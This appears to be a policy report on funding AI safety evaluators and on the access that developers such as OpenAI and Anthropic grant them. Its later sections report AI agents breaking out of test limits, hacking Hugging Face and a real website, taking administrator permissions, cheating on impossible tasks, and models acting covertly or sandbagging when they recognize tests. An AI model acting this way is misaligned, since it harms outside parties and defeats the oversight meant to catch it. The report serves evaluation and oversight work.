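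In the 2025 results, several applicants received all or nearly all of their recommended funding from a single track. A Cornell University lab that studies responsible AI received a recommendation of $170,000, all of it from the fairness track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, got about $1.6 million, almost entirely from the freedom track. With twelve recommenders, an applicant can also get funding because just one of them overrates it. The fund recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned the choice.

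SFF partly corrects for this with a simulated thirteenth recommender, whose values are the average of the other twelve's. It directed $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated recommender, so it seems to have had broad support without being many recommenders' favorite.

### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives several individuals a budget each and lets them choose recipients on their own. Each one looks for projects or reads proposals, then asks the donor or a host organization to pay the chosen recipients. Speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) work this way. SFF says most organizations get their money within a month of a speculator's approval.

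SFF refills each speculator's budget according to how highly the recommenders later rate that speculator's grants, and a very highly rated grant can earn back more than it cost. This discourages careless giving, but it also rewards speculators for guessing what the recommenders will like.

Some regrantors have more room to follow their own taste. Manifund, an online platform for charitable projects, gave individuals money to distribute in its EA Community Choice initiative. One of them said in *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* that an applicant's track record was very important, but that a few months of real effort on a project would count, and that an elite university or impressive CV was not necessary. A regrantor could give an applicant an answer within days, but an applicant the regrantor had never heard of might have nobody else to ask.

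### How far reviewers agree

Disagreements like Ana and Ben's are common. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The 43 reviewers rated and critiqued the same group of 25 real applications, and the study found no agreement about quality. Reviewers who listed similar numbers of strengths and weaknesses did not give similar scores either. An applicant's result seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

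Panel discussion increased agreement among reviewers on the same panel, but not between panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. Discussion apparently led each panel to a consensus that another panel would not have reached.

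*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) raises a serious objection to reading this as proof that grant review is random. The NIH had funded all 25 applications, so reviewers were comparing good proposals with other good proposals, and the results can't show whether they could tell good proposals from bad ones. In data covering the full range of quality, including 2,076 NIH applications, reliability was above 0.6. The paper also shows that with few reviewers per proposal, the estimate can be zero even when there is some agreement.

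In the largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, so most of the variation came from something other than the application.

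Averaging helps, at a rate given by the Spearman-Brown formula. If one review has reliability r, the average of n independent reviews has reliability

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If a single reviewer's score has a reliability (r) of 0.25, averaging three reviewers' scores raises it to 0.5 and averaging nine raises it to 0.75, which researchers often treat as the threshold for good reliability. The Norwegian funders averaged between three and five reviews per application and would have needed 8 to 14 to reach that threshold. Few funders could afford that many reviews, and in AI safety many of the qualified reviewers would be applying for the same money.

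Choosing better reviewers may not reduce disagreement much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable habits, such as one reviewer being stricter than another, explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than average, perhaps because experts see more issues on which informed people differ. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement in a European Union program in which three experts usually assessed each proposal, though differences in method make the results hard to compare.

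Reviewers can probably recognize a poor proposal but are much worse at ranking the good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the weaker applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top ones. Part of this gap comes from the scoring scale, because the fundable range was so narrow that a small difference in opinion could move a strong application across the cutoff.

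None of these studies covers AI safety funders or the S-process. SFF's recommenders talk to each other and can change their minds, but they have little time. Zvi had well over 100 applications, read most of them once, and spent at most 30 to 60 minutes on the phone about any of them. Judgments made this quickly are probably not much more reliable than those of medical reviewers.

### Partial lotteries

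In a partial lottery, reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough, and the funder draws winners at random from those until the money runs out. A funder might use this method if reviewers can spot weak proposals but can't rank strong ones. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) mentions partial lotteries as a possible response to the findings of Pier and colleagues.

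If the bar were an average of 5, all three of Ana and Ben's applicants would enter the draw. The $1 million covers any two of their requests in full, so each applicant would have a two in three chance of a grant. The obvious objection to a lottery is that the nonprofit, which has the highest average, would have no better chance than the professor. If Ana is right about the nonprofit, the funder would be ignoring useful information.

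The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery since 2022 to award its small research grants, which are worth about £10,000 each. Swain (2022), in *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method*, cited the time spent applying and assessing as one reason for the change. The program receives about 900 applications a round and funds 27% of them, according to SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias*.

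Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* reported that after four rounds of the lottery, non-white researchers' share of applications had risen from 25% to 35%, and their share of awards from 19% to 34%. On these figures, non-white applicants were about 30% less likely to win than white applicants before the lottery, and about 4% less likely afterward. The narrower gap is what a random draw should produce if both groups qualify for the draw at similar rates. The earlier gap could have come from bias or from other differences between the applicants, such as seniority.

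The British Academy had the impression that applications rose because the lottery attracted people who had previously ruled themselves out. It had no comparison group, however, so publicity or wider changes in universities may have contributed. In *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the Academy announced that the lottery would continue until 2028.

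These figures show who got the money, but not whether the research it funded was better or worse. The British Academy's *Promising results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* named two outside experts, Philip Clarke and Adrian Barnett, who are helping to assess the trial, and said a full analysis of its long-term value would follow. A safety funder would especially want to know how the lottery affects the best projects, since one excellent test of a dangerous ability could be worth more than a dozen adequate ones.

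### Small and unknown applicants

Applying takes time even for those who fail. If an application takes two weeks, British Academy applicants together spend more than seven weeks of work for each £10,000 grant. At the AI Safety Fund's success rate of at most 11%, applicants would spend at least 18 weeks per grant, though the grants are much larger. A large nonprofit can hire someone to write applications, while a professor has to take the time from research or teaching.

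A lottery could reduce the effort applicants put into each proposal, because nobody gains by polishing one that is already good enough to qualify. But it could increase the total effort if it attracts many more applicants for the same budget. SFF reduces paperwork by using one form for both speculation grants and the main round.

Applicants may struggle to get their applications read closely. SFF's recommenders need only skim applications that have a speculation grant, and they can ignore most others. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, so an unknown group must usually impress a speculator before a recommender will consider it. Zvi felt most confident when a trusted person was involved in a project or vouched for it, or when there was excellent work to check, and said emphatically that this favors insiders.

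Regranting depends even more on personal networks, though a regrantor with unusual contacts may find people no panel would notice. Panels and lotteries at least consider applications from strangers. Oliver Habryka, who built the S-process, said in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he would like a funding system that requires less trust.

The methods also differ greatly in speed. An S-process round takes six to eight months. The British Academy closed applications for its current round on November 5, 2025 and promised results by April 15, 2026, according to its *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025). The AI Safety Fund's second round took 11 months. Even a speculation grant might arrive too late for a model due out in three weeks, so anyone who wants to test new models needs to already have funding.

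The S-process does produce small grants. Of the 88 recommendations SFF listed in 2025, 18 were for less than $100,000, and the smallest was $15,950. But the fund cannot pay independent researchers unless they find a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive and manage the money for them, whereas a professor could apply through a university.

About $9.7 million of the 2025 total came with another condition, which required recipients to raise money elsewhere before SFF would match it. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted such terms. The condition applied to $428,000 of METR's $548,000, though METR was well funded and probably had little trouble meeting it. A University of Toronto research group had to find matching donors for half of its $101,000. SFF hopes the condition will make recipients less dependent on one funder, but groups that already have several funders can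 meet it most easily.

### A few large grants or many small ones

SFF's eight largest recommendations in 2025, each over $1 million, made up about a third of the total. Concentrating money like this has good practical reasons, especially for testing unreleased models. A nonprofit with 30 staff can drop other work when a developer offers it four days with a model, while ten groups of three would each struggle to finish a useful test in that time. A new group could also win a grant but not get access to an unreleased model.

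Zvi and other recommenders had different concerns about pay. The others worried that some salaries were too high, since the same money could fund two similar projects if salaries were lower. Zvi was more worried that nonprofits pay too little to attract the best people, who could work for AI companies instead. Funders can also check an established organization's published work, which may be better evidence than a proposal.

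One argument for spreading money among applicants is that each additional dollar given to the same group does less good. METR, for example, has said that it struggles to hire even with plenty of money. In 2024, Zvi thought METR did great work but preferred to save most of the money for groups that would find it harder to replace the funding. Several evaluators with different methods can also catch one another's mistakes, and public scrutiny continues if one loses access or funding.

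There may be no single ranking of applicants from which to choose the best few. In a discussion of *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, one commenter noted that mentors at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, each select people by their own criteria. The last person admitted is therefore not necessarily the weakest.

The evidence on grant review casts doubt on funders' ability to pick the best few proposals from a strong field, but not on the practical case for large teams, which is based on deadlines and access. Donors could reasonably give a few organizations large grants to test models before release, and use quick small grants or a lottery to fund research on models that are already public. A hundred grants of $10,000 would cost $1 million, less than SFF recommended for Palisade Research in 2025.

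## How developers ration access to their models

A grant can pay a researcher's salary, but the researcher still needs the developer's permission to test a model before its release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer outsiders several kinds of access, and fewer people get the deeper kinds. The range starts with an ordinary paid account and, at OpenAI and Anthropic, extends to working inside the company.

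| Route | Who can get it | What the developer looks for | What it provides | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public account | Anyone in a supported country | Payment and compliance with its terms | Released models | OpenAI hears appeals against suspensions |
| Free credits | Researchers, mostly at universities and research organizations | A topic the company wants studied | Released models, free up to a limit | Apply again |
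| Fellowship | Individual researchers | Research ability and references, at OpenAI | Pay, a mentor and credits | No appeal announced |
| Restricted release | Organizations in certain fields | Security or biomedical work | A model with fewer safeguards | Not known |
| Testing before release | Evaluators and government institutes that the developer picks | Expertise in a particular risk | Unreleased models, often for only days | Negotiate |
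| Work inside the company | A handful of evaluators | Expertise and independence, at Anthropic | Unreleased models, internal records and some contact with staff | Negotiate |

### Public accounts and free credits

Anyone with an account can test released models, but the developer decides which research tools come with the account. In 2025 Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* listed fine-tuning, which trains a model further on the user's own data, and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. The version of the page that Tech Dev Notes (2026) copied in June 2026 mentions neither. Google may still offer both elsewhere, but a research group whose method depends on such a tool has no assurance that it will remain available.

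OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in free credits to researchers at universities, research organizations and nonprofits that do research, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. OpenAI staff check that the proposal fits the program's priorities and that the applicant and institution are genuine. They review applications every three months, and the credits take another four to six weeks to arrive, so someone who just misses a review may wait about four months. The company especially wants to help researchers with little money, according to its *Researcher Access Program application*.

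Anthropic also awards $1,000 in credits, rarely more, and only for work on AI safety and alignment topics that it considers a high priority. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) explains that staff review applications monthly and receive thousands each month. Staff can reject an application for any reason and do not notify unsuccessful applicants, who may reapply later. Google's program is open only to people at academic institutions and academic research organizations. Google also reviews applications monthly and can withdraw credits at its discretion.

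OpenAI's and Anthropic's credits cover only public models, so they would not help the professor and two students who want to test a model before its release. The sums are also small. A credit of $1,000 can pay for a modest experiment, but it is at most a third of one percent of what Brundage and colleagues estimate the lightest kind of audit costs.

OpenAI has been more generous to scientists who use its models in their own fields. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that 100,000 researchers would get free access to OpenAI's most advanced models through 2027, and that each could invite four colleagues. A shortage of computing power therefore probably doesn't explain why the safety credits are so small.

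Personal contacts can also affect access. People who receive Anthropic's credits must follow its ordinary usage policy, even if they are studying how well its safeguards resist attack. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to request an exemption. Anthropic directs others to a program that rewards people for finding weaknesses in its safeguards.

### Fellowships and restricted releases

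Fellowships give outsiders pay and expert help, but not necessarily better access. OpenAI (2026) invited applications in April for a Safety Fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and an OpenAI mentor, but no access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of research. In choosing fellows, it prioritizes research ability and judgment over formal credentials but requires references.

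Anthropic runs a similar program in which fellows work on some of its highest-priority safety questions. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Programs like these may do more to relieve the shortage of trained evaluators than to widen access to the models. They also let developers influence what their future critics learn to study.

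A developer may also withhold a finished model from the public and offer it to selected organizations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through its Project Glasswing program, it gave the model to organizations that would use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

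Anthropic has since made this kind of split routine. In November it released one model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets security researchers before giving them more permissive models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI's program does not cover other kinds of testing.

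There is a good case for restricting a model's release to give defenders a head start over attackers. But the people who get access are chosen to use the model, and they have no particular duty to check the developer's claims about it. Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was too capable to release widely was important to the public, and the restriction made that claim harder for outsiders to test.

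### Testing before release and inside the company

Developers usually arrange tests of unreleased models with one organization at a time. OpenAI worked with the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs on tests of its o3 model, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Outside testers received early versions of o3 as well as release candidates. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside tests help confirm its safety claims and protect against blind spots.

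Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), safety researchers could apply to test forthcoming models, including o3-mini, through the API. OpenAI could review their inputs and interrupt or cancel the service. Anthropic offers access to its unreleased models only through "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships."

By October 2026 Anthropic was sorting its outside evaluators into three levels, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. SecureBio was at the lowest level, where evaluators carried out narrow reviews, and those at the middle level received more information. METR was the only organization at the top level. Six of its staff got company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

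Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic itself decides who meets them.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. That month the company also said outsiders could assess its models during training, although it named no partner and set no terms, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. The agreements that followed in November gave each of the four organizations a different task:

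- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

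OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team. NPR reported that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, thezvi observes, though this is arguably what the public most needs an insider to find out.

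An evaluator who wants more than the developer offers can only negotiate or complain in public. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, even though Altman had promised much more. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something smaller. METR is among the best-known evaluators, so a less established one would probably have less bargaining power.

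### Three dimensions of access

"Deep access" can mean a complete view of a model for two days, or months of querying it with no information about its training. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider access to the model, information about it, and the time available separately. They combine the three into levels, AL1 to AL3, which they believe correspond to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

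| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including the model's written-out reasoning, versions from different points in training and a version trained without refusals | Gray-box: adds log-probabilities and fine-tuning | White-box: adds a full view of the model's internal activity and more control over fine-tuning |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and how its safeguards work | Adds the detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | Adds the detailed contents of the training data and full internal test reports |
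| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the results |

AL1 already gives evaluators much more access than a public account. They can turn off the filters around the model and use a version that doesn't refuse requests, which helps show whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or just refuses to use it. But evaluators with AL1 can still miss behavior that is rare or that appears only after an input they didn't think to try. For example, a model may have a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger could ask thousands of questions without finding the backdoor.

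Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If a model gives a particular answer about once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With the log-probabilities available at AL2, the evaluator can calculate how likely a specific answer is without waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

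Evaluators at AL2 can still miss deception that never appears in what the model writes. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or hold back because it recognizes a test. Signs of this may show up in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Evaluators get full access to these only at AL3.

Evaluators with AL3 access should miss the least, but when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box testing on closed commercial models. The evidence for its value came from models whose weights anyone can download. Even with AL3 access, an evaluator could study a model thoroughly and never notice staff ignoring a safety rule, because the access levels do not include interviews or internal messages.

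Ample access of one kind cannot fully make up for a lack of another. For example, a backdoor is very hard to find with black-box access even if the evaluator has all the training data, and hundreds of pages of documents are of little use to an evaluator with three days to read them. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

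Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, far less time than even AL1 requires. The professor's model is due out in three weeks, or 15 business days, so nobody could give it a full AL1 test unless the developer postponed the release. But during a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

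OpenAI's new arrangements allow more time, since Transluce's six weeks come to about 30 business days. They also seem to offer more information. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had shared more about its training data than AL1 requires, but OpenAI now promises its assessors relevant training data. The access levels don't measure how much of the company's work an evaluator may examine, however, so METR could have excellent access to one training run and learn nothing about the next.

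### Apollo Research's case for looking inside

Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worried that the model might have recognized the tests. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argues more generally that a model that can tell tests from real use might behave well only during tests. Black-box testing would then make the model look safer than it is.

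The best evidence comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on o3. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed such passages, the rate at which o3 acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both changes were in the expected direction, which makes them hard to attribute to chance or to a side effect of editing the text.

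A model's written reasoning does not always reveal that it has recognized a test. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of silent recognition at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned being tested in writing at a rate of 0.8%. An evaluator who could see only the writing would have missed most of these cases.

Apollo concludes that evaluators need, at a minimum, access to the model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. Some developers can also adjust a model's internal activity to make it less likely to classify its situation as a test, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool. More generally, it argues that these evaluators should get every kind of access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they do not need it.

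The argument for equal access is persuasive. If Anthropic needed activations to judge Mythos Preview properly, an outsider needs them too. But Apollo goes beyond its evidence when it says evaluators must assume that awareness of testing materially affects every black-box result. The experiments cover only a few models, and a method that interprets activations as thoughts can be wrong. Apollo would also benefit from deeper access, since it tests models for deception and the access would make that work more valuable.

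Despite its title, the proposal does not require developers to hand over copies of their weights, which matters because weight theft is one of their greatest fears. Evaluators could instead examine activations through a controlled interface or in an isolated environment, and Apollo expects sensitive tests could work this way.

### The security objection

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Giving the information to a few evaluators instead is a reasonable compromise, but each additional person who has it could leak it. Possible misuse and the demands on developers' staff are also reasons for caution.

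Research access has led to a serious leak before. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the model's full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Evaluators who work through an interface or on the company's premises, however, do not need a copy.

Other known cases have little to do with evaluators. Employees and customers can also pose risks, though developers still need both. Hurel and colleagues cite US charges that a former Google employee stole trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems, and OpenAI's suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied abilities from OpenAI's models using large numbers of automated queries.

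Tests can also cause harm by accident. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted on the public internet, outside the intended limits of the exercise, during evaluations by two outside partners, UK AISI and the security company Irregular. Both were testing hacking ability with reduced safeguards. UK AISI identified 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest a model from another company. It noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. In Irregular's evaluation, a model broke into a real website.

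OpenAI responded by promising to review how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It also planned to set expectations for how to isolate and monitor a test and when to stop it. It did not propose to end outside testing.

These incidents support the developers' caution more strongly than most of the hypothetical threats do. UK AISI is far larger than most evaluators, and smaller groups would probably find it harder to contain a capable model. But OpenAI had also lost control of its own agents in July, when they hacked Hugging Face, so keeping tests inside the company doesn't guarantee safety. The incidents are a better argument for better-controlled test environments, which developers could supply, than for fewer evaluators.

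### RUSI's framework for safer access

The most detailed attempt to match risks with safeguards comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank. With support from Google, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier developers. They identified seven categories of security risk:

- model theft, in which someone obtains a working copy of the model;
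- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one;
- model manipulation, which means tampering with the model itself;
- safety bypass, which means getting around its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- credential compromise, such as the theft of an evaluator's password;
- access persistence, in which an account keeps working after the evaluation ends.

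The framework rates how much each type of access adds to each risk. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall. Read-only access carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure but less risk of tampering. Even ordinary questioning carries a medium risk of theft, because a competitor can train a new model on the answers.

These ratings help more with choosing protections than with deciding whom to admit. Any customer can query a released model, so an evaluator who does the same adds very little risk. Hurel and colleagues also call the ratings indicative, acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and say their real-world examples do not necessarily involve outside evaluation.

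Many of the proposed safeguards are standard practice in cybersecurity. Evaluators would get only the access their test requires, their accounts would expire automatically, and the developer would log what they did. Evaluators would also report security breaches and destroy sensitive data afterward. For work that involves the weights, a developer could use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs approved programs on secret data without letting the user copy it. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves are not yet convenient, partly because all parties must be online at the same time.

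On-site work avoids some of these technical problems. A developer can screen visitors, escort them, and let them read documents in a secure room without taking copies. Banks, drug companies and their regulators already use similar arrangements. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a frontier developer can give outsiders office space and internal tools when it wants to, though it is too early to know how well this protects Anthropic's secrets.

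Supervising evaluators takes employees' time, which is scarcest just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and use standard terms instead of negotiating new ones each time. OpenAI has instead agreed to different terms with each of its four assessors. That may be sensible in a pilot, since the assessors' tasks differ, but doing the same with forty would take a lot of staff time.

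Hurel and colleagues also want developers, evaluators and governments to share practices, learn from incidents and adopt a common vocabulary. They suggest AL1 to AL3 for this vocabulary, but their version of the levels differs from the original. Charnock and colleagues include a model's raw reasoning and standing instructions in AL1, while the RUSI framework moves both to AL2 and does not specify how long access should last. A developer could therefore offer "AL1 access" for two days and meet the RUSI definition but fall well short of the original.

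Stronger security could also make it harder for small groups to get access. The RUSI framework calls for background screening and a security assessment of evaluators before they receive access. A nonprofit with 30 staff can assign someone to handle these requirements, but a professor with two students might take longer to qualify than to run the tests. A developer could spare them much of the work by providing a secure room or a ready-made test environment, which would also give it less reason to turn them away on security grounds.

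## What an access agreement controls

A developer that decides to let an evaluator in signs an access agreement with it, which sets what the evaluator may see, for how long, and what it may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that these agreements cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. It adds that it is hard to predict every kind of access an evaluator will need. So it also matters who decides whether to grant requests for more access.

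People who read an evaluation rarely see the contract it was done under. OpenAI's contracts are better documented than most, because the company has published some of its clauses and several evaluators have described theirs.

### OpenAI's testing terms

In November 2025 OpenAI described three kinds of outside work: running independent tests, reviewing OpenAI's methods, and having subject experts try out a model and fill in surveys about it. The contract's scope determines which of these an evaluator does. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI designed and ran these experiments itself and asked outsiders to review them instead of repeating them, because few organizations outside the major AI companies could run experiments of that size. The reviewers' advice changed the final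 procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others.

By default, OpenAI gives testers the models it intends to release, and it gives deeper access only when a test requires it. For GPT-5, organizations testing for cybersecurity and biological risks compared versions with and without safeguards, and several evaluators read the model's raw reasoning. Where necessary, OpenAI also agreed not to retain testers' data. This protects the evaluator, because a company that kept the test questions could train its next model on them. SecureBio forbids developers from training on any part of its tests and keeps some of its tasks entirely private.

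The clauses on publication are stricter. In one contract excerpt, an evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing noncommercial research. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, the evaluator's own work based on them, and the terms of the contract.

Suppose the specialized nonprofit signs such a contract and finds, two weeks before release, that the new model gives dangerous help with laboratory biology. The nonprofit cannot publish this without OpenAI's permission. It may still need permission after the release, because the contract's definition of an unreleased model covers individual versions. If the nonprofit tested an early version and OpenAI released a later one, the original results stay confidential. The nonprofit could repeat its test on the public model. Under another excerpt, apparently from a different contract, it could publish the new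 results without approval, and confidentiality would end after two years for everything except trade secrets. The professor, who has signed nothing, could test the public model and publish right away.

OpenAI argues that confidentiality agreements let it share information it would otherwise have to withhold. It says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists METR, Apollo Research and Irregular among the evaluators that have published after such a review, so requiring approval has not amounted to a ban on publishing. But readers of an approved report can't tell what the evaluator removed to get approval. If the contract's terms are also secret, they may not even know that the evaluator needed approval.

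### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how these clauses work. On July 29, 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. Their findings appeared on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

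The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. These were close to questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior. Of the seven, this question was the most likely to shift some of the blame from the model to the test. It was still reasonable to ask, and METR found that impossible tasks in the test had driven agents to look for ways to cheat.

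The agreement excluded three of METR's own questions: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes.

The question about a wider pattern has since become more important. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control." Readers cannot use METR's report to judge that claim.

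OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to an internal software repository on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. Hugging Face's account supports the end date, but the agreement did not let METR check the start date. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that they kept compromising OpenAI's systems after July 13. The investigators could not look into either.

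The end date also kept METR from fully verifying some evidence from within the period. OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had obtained administrator permissions on a system that ran the board's software. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have altered the messages, but could not rule it out because it had no transcripts from those last days.

### How the terms changed during the visit

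OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. At first it gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators could use this sample to learn what known attackers had done, but not to learn reliably about everyone else on the message board.

METR raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited the team back for August 5 and 6. METR still noted gaps in its second draft, so OpenAI invited the team again for August 15 and 16. This time OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simpler search for agents that used the main board. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts. To check how complete they were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded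 that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The extra days improved the report. Until the third visit, for example, the investigators mistook an agent's name for a stage in one of the agents' projects. But METR had started with only two days, and the other four depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but it had no direct access to the company's systems.

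The investigators also could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone outside from putting the model back in a similar situation and changing one detail to see whether it behaved differently. METR could read the reasons the agents had written down for their actions but could not test them this way.

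OpenAI provided free API credits to analyze the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. That is 400 times what OpenAI normally gives an academic researcher, and not far below the average grant in the AI Safety Fund's second round. OpenAI also let the team process up to 400 million tokens a minute, instead of 40 million. Without the credits, the three-person team could not have analyzed the material in time.

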